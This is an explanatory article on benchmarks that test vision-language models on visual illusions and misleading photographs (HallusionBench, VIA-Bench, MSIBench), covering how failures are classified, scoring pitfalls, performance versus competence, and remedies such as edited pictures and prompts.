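*Seeing Is Believing?* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, February 2026) presented VIA-Bench, which includes classical illusions and oddities such as a hand with six fingers. *Beyond What Meets the Eye* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, August 2026) presented MSIBench, a set of photographs of real scenes that happen to mislead. In one, a mug full of milk seems upside down because the surface of the milk looks like the bottom of the mug.

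| Benchmark | Material | How it sorts failures | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| HallusionBench | 346 images, 1,129 yes/no questions | A decision tree | GPT-4V's failures: 21.9% language hallucination, 46.2% visual illusion, 32.0% mixed |
| VIA-Bench | 1,004 multiple-choice questions | Selected cases, without counts | Best model 69.2% correct, people 93.3% |
| MSIBench | 904 photographs, 3,723 questions and tasks | Three stages of processing | Grok 4.1 Fast's failures: 45.8% observation, 33.7% grounding, 20.5% reasoning |

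HallusionBench's decision tree classifies failures by comparing a model's answers to the same question about an original picture and an edited version. If the answer about the original is wrong, the failure is a visual illusion. If the model is right about the original but gives the same answer for the edited picture, where that answer is wrong, the failure is a language hallucination.

The rule for language hallucinations can't distinguish between reliance on memory and poor sight. A model will also repeat its answer if it doesn't notice that one line is now longer, or if it always says "yes". Guan and colleagues test for a "yes" bias first, and warn that the diagnosis is less useful for a model that fails that test. But they have no control that shows the same difference in length without the inducer.

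The tree assigns causes even to the errors of a model that guesses at random. Suppose the right answers are "yes" for the original picture and "no" for the edited one. A guessing model will get both right a quarter of the time, and the tree will classify one third of the remaining cases as language hallucinations and two thirds as visual illusions. GPT-4V's failures, excluding the mixed ones, split 32% to 68%. GPT-4V wasn't simply guessing, since it answered 67.58% of all questions correctly, and its figures include other kinds of question. Still, a split like this is weak evidence about causes unless the tester compares it with the split that guessing would produce.

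On VIA-Bench, a model can do well in some categories without seeing the images. GPT-4 Turbo scored 87.95% on motion illusions this way, presumably because it assumed that still pictures don't move. Hou and colleagues randomly reversed the wording of some yes/no questions so that always answering "yes" would not earn a good overall score. A tester would have to ask both versions about the same picture to find out which errors come from a habit of saying "yes".

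Hou and colleagues conclude from the models' written reasoning that most errors begin with a visual misperception. They also observed models extracting the right information but answering from prior knowledge instead. Both patterns are plausible, but written reasoning is uncertain evidence for either, because the team also found that models often produce a convincing justification for an answer that was wrong from the start. Matched controls would be needed to tell whether a misperception comes from limited resolution, a shortcut or a principled code.

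MSIBench locates failures more precisely. In an observation failure, the model missed the relevant evidence or picked the wrong evidence. In one example, it mistook the ear of a cat in the background for the fur of the cat in front. In a grounding failure, the model identified the right evidence but connected it wrongly, often because of prior knowledge, as when it mistook a shadow on a hippo for a harness. In a reasoning failure, the model got the layout of the whole scene wrong.

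It is hard to tell from a wrong answer why a model misread a photograph. A model might wrongly report a harness in a zoo photograph because it expects one there or because it can't tell a dark shadow from a black strap. MSIBench labels each photograph with one of five mechanisms, such as an ambiguous boundary or an unusual angle, but these labels describe why the picture misleads people. To test whether the same mechanism misleads a model, the tester has to change that feature of the photograph. For example, the model mistook a wall for the floor in one photograph turned by 90 degrees, and a simple control would be to turn the picture upright.

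MSIBench's scoring is also open to some doubt, because Gemini 3.1 Pro drafted the questions and judged the open-ended answers, and Gemini 3.5 Flash, from the same family, came first by a wide margin. In a pilot study, the judge's accuracy was just over 93%. Gemini 3.5 Flash also led on the true-or-false questions, which need no judge, so favourable judging can't be the whole explanation. People checked the questions in two rounds.

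### Performance and competence

A model may fail a test even though it has the ability the test is meant to measure. In 2020, the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied an old distinction from cognitive science to this problem in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*. Competence is what a system knows or can do, and performance is what it does under particular conditions. Firestone argued that researchers often treat a difference in performance between people and machines as a difference in competence, even though the two faced different constraints.

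On the motion illusions in VIA-Bench, Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.87% when a program looked for its final answer in the required format, and 99.36% when another language model judged the same responses. Unless the judge was far too lenient, most of the apparent errors came from how the model presented its answers. Hou and colleagues also counted a response as wrong if the service returned nothing because the output was too long.

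People can also fail for reasons unrelated to sight. For example, someone may see a dog clearly but not know its breed. In the ImageNet review, the best human labeller correctly identified 99.0% of objects but only 95.4% of organisms.

Firestone recommends three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer. Experimenters can give machines human limits, for example by blurring the pictures. They can give people the machine's limits, such as a fixed list of labels. Or they can adapt the task to each, so that both can show the same ability. These changes can conflict, so the experimenter has to decide which ability to compare.

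Models and people should also be scored under the same conditions. On the 1,000 images that people had also labelled, the vision transformer scored 97.8% and the best person 97.4%. But Vasudevan and colleagues had reviewed the transformer's rejected answers a second time, in detail, and changed the labels based on that review. The 0.4-point gap is only four images, so the same review of the person's rejected answers could have changed the result.

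The distinction can become an excuse if someone blames every failure on the conditions. A claim of competence therefore needs a condition in which the model succeeds, which Question 2 provides. A model that measures plain lines correctly has shown that it can compare lengths, so the tester can then ask why it doesn't when the lines have fins.

### Whether "principled" excuses a failure

The tester records the cause of a failure separately from whether the answer was correct. An item whose failure is classed as principled still counts as failed if the task needs the physical fact.

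Yang and colleagues asked models to plan how to put a straw into the mug of milk. A plan that began with turning the mug over would spill the milk, even if it was based on an expectation that holds for most mugs. A benchmark that gave credit for such a plan would be useless for choosing a household robot.

A principled failure is in some ways worse than an accidental one, because it should recur on every picture of the same kind, and anyone who understands the code can make more such pictures. How much this matters depends on how common these pictures are in use and whether anyone has a reason to create them.

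### Three cases

When Watanabe reversed the fins in a Müller-Lyer figure, Claude Sonnet 5.5 switched its choice to the line that now had the tails. The question was which line *looks* longer, so a benchmark item that counted this answer as wrong because the lines are equal would be faulty.

If another model gives the same answer when asked which line is *actually* longer, it has made a real error. If it also judges plain lines correctly and its answer switches when the fins are reversed, three explanations remain after the first four questions. The model may be comparing overall width, using a code for length that includes part of the fins, or repeating a learned description of the figure. The failure remains classified as unexplained until the tester measures how the error grows with the size of the fins and then alters the network activity that encodes length.

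Watanabe's models also reported a triangle in most of the Kanizsa controls, where the discs' notches face outwards. The tester should first check the question, because three discs do mark the corners of a triangle. Asking whether the picture contains a triangle with visible edges would be clearer.

If the models still say "yes", their answer doesn't depend on the notches that make people see illusory edges, so there is no reason to call it a principled code for those edges. Recall is the most likely class, since the controls look much like the famous figure. To rule out response bias, the tester should ask whether the triangle is *absent*, and show pictures that look nothing like the figure, such as three plain discs in a row.

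In a left-right reversal, a model shown a red square to the left of a blue one answers "right". The answer key is correct for squares but may not be for people, because "left of the man" can mean the viewer's left or the man's own left.

The tester then flips the picture. If the model still answers "right", response bias is likely, especially if it gives the same answer to a blank image, as Qwen2.5-VL-3B usually did when it was wrong. If the model answers "left", it is wrong both times but has registered the order of the squares. It may have confused the square in question with the reference square. Like other spatial misreadings, this failure is unexplained until an intervention identifies its source.

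Researchers produced reversals by mirroring the encoder's position code. Because the edit caused these reversals, they don't show that the unaltered code causes errors on ordinary pictures.

### Choosing a remedy

| Class | Remedy | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty item | Correct or drop the item | Rescore every model, including those that had passed |
| Limit of resolution | Enlarge the relevant part, or use a sharper encoder | Repeat the smallest differences that failed |
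| Response bias | Balance the training answers and ask opposite questions | Compare the two answers for each picture |
| Recall | Remove the familiar context, or train on lookalikes | Use new lookalikes with both possible answers |
| Shortcut | Train on pictures in which the cue and the property vary separately | Test a different collection |
| Principled code misapplied | Add a measuring tool or a reference line for such pictures | Check that accuracy on ordinary pictures hasn't fallen |
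| Unexplained | Test further before changing the model | Repeat the six questions |

Changing the picture has worked well for classical illusions. For the Ebbinghaus discs, Zha and colleagues removed the surrounding circles, mirrored one half of the picture and laid it over the other, so a visible ring meant the discs differed in size. For lines that look bent, they added a straight reference grid. With these changes, tailored prompts and a vote over five answers, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.48% on the full set of 630 test images. A simpler version of the system had scored 56.67%.

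The full set is a better guide than the small sample on which the system reached 98.41%. The simpler methods' percentages on that sample are consistent with a total of 51 pictures, while 98.41% is consistent with 62 out of 63, so the methods may not all have been tested on the same pictures.

For the Müller-Lyer lines, Zha and colleagues changed only the prompt, instructing the model to answer "not equal" only if the difference was truly dramatic. This instruction biases responses towards "equal", which may raise the score because it helps with the original figure, but it also makes small real differences easier to miss. Across all the illusions, accuracy was 98.57% on the originals and 82.38% on the altered versions.

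A general instruction to reason step by step had little effect on VIA-Bench scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 55.01% without it and 54.86% with it. Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved from 79% to 94% on motion illusions, but Hou and colleagues found that it had relied on the assumption that pictures are still. The instruction raised its score by encouraging an answer that can be given without looking at the image.

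More specific prompts can help some models. On MSIBench, Yang and colleagues told models to inspect the evidence, then relate the objects to one another, then work out the physical state of the scene. GPT-5.5's average accuracy rose by 15.8 points to 64.40%, while three open models gained an average of only 2.8 points. One possible explanation is that GPT-5.5 had often failed to use information it could extract, while the open models had more often failed to extract it. But the prompt changed several things at once, so the result doesn't establish either diagnosis.

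Further training did more for the open models, five of which gained an average of 15.2 points after training on 1,630 tasks about locating objects, describing scenes and planning actions. The tasks weren't about illusions, but 600 of the 1,000 training images came from MSIBench itself. The test used the benchmark's other 304 images, so some of the gain may come from familiarity with this kind of photograph. Testing the models on misleading photographs from another source would help show whether it does.

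Fixing a failure doesn't show which class it belongs to. Removing the circles around the Ebbinghaus discs would help both a model that recognises the figure and recalls the usual answer and a model whose code for size includes the surroundings. Zha and colleagues interpret their improvement as separating perception from memory, but the improvement alone can't rule out the second explanation. A tester could distinguish the two by keeping something around the discs but making the figure unfamiliar, for example by replacing the circles with irregular shapes of the same size. A model that had relied on recall should then improve, while one whose code includes the surroundings should make much the same error as before.
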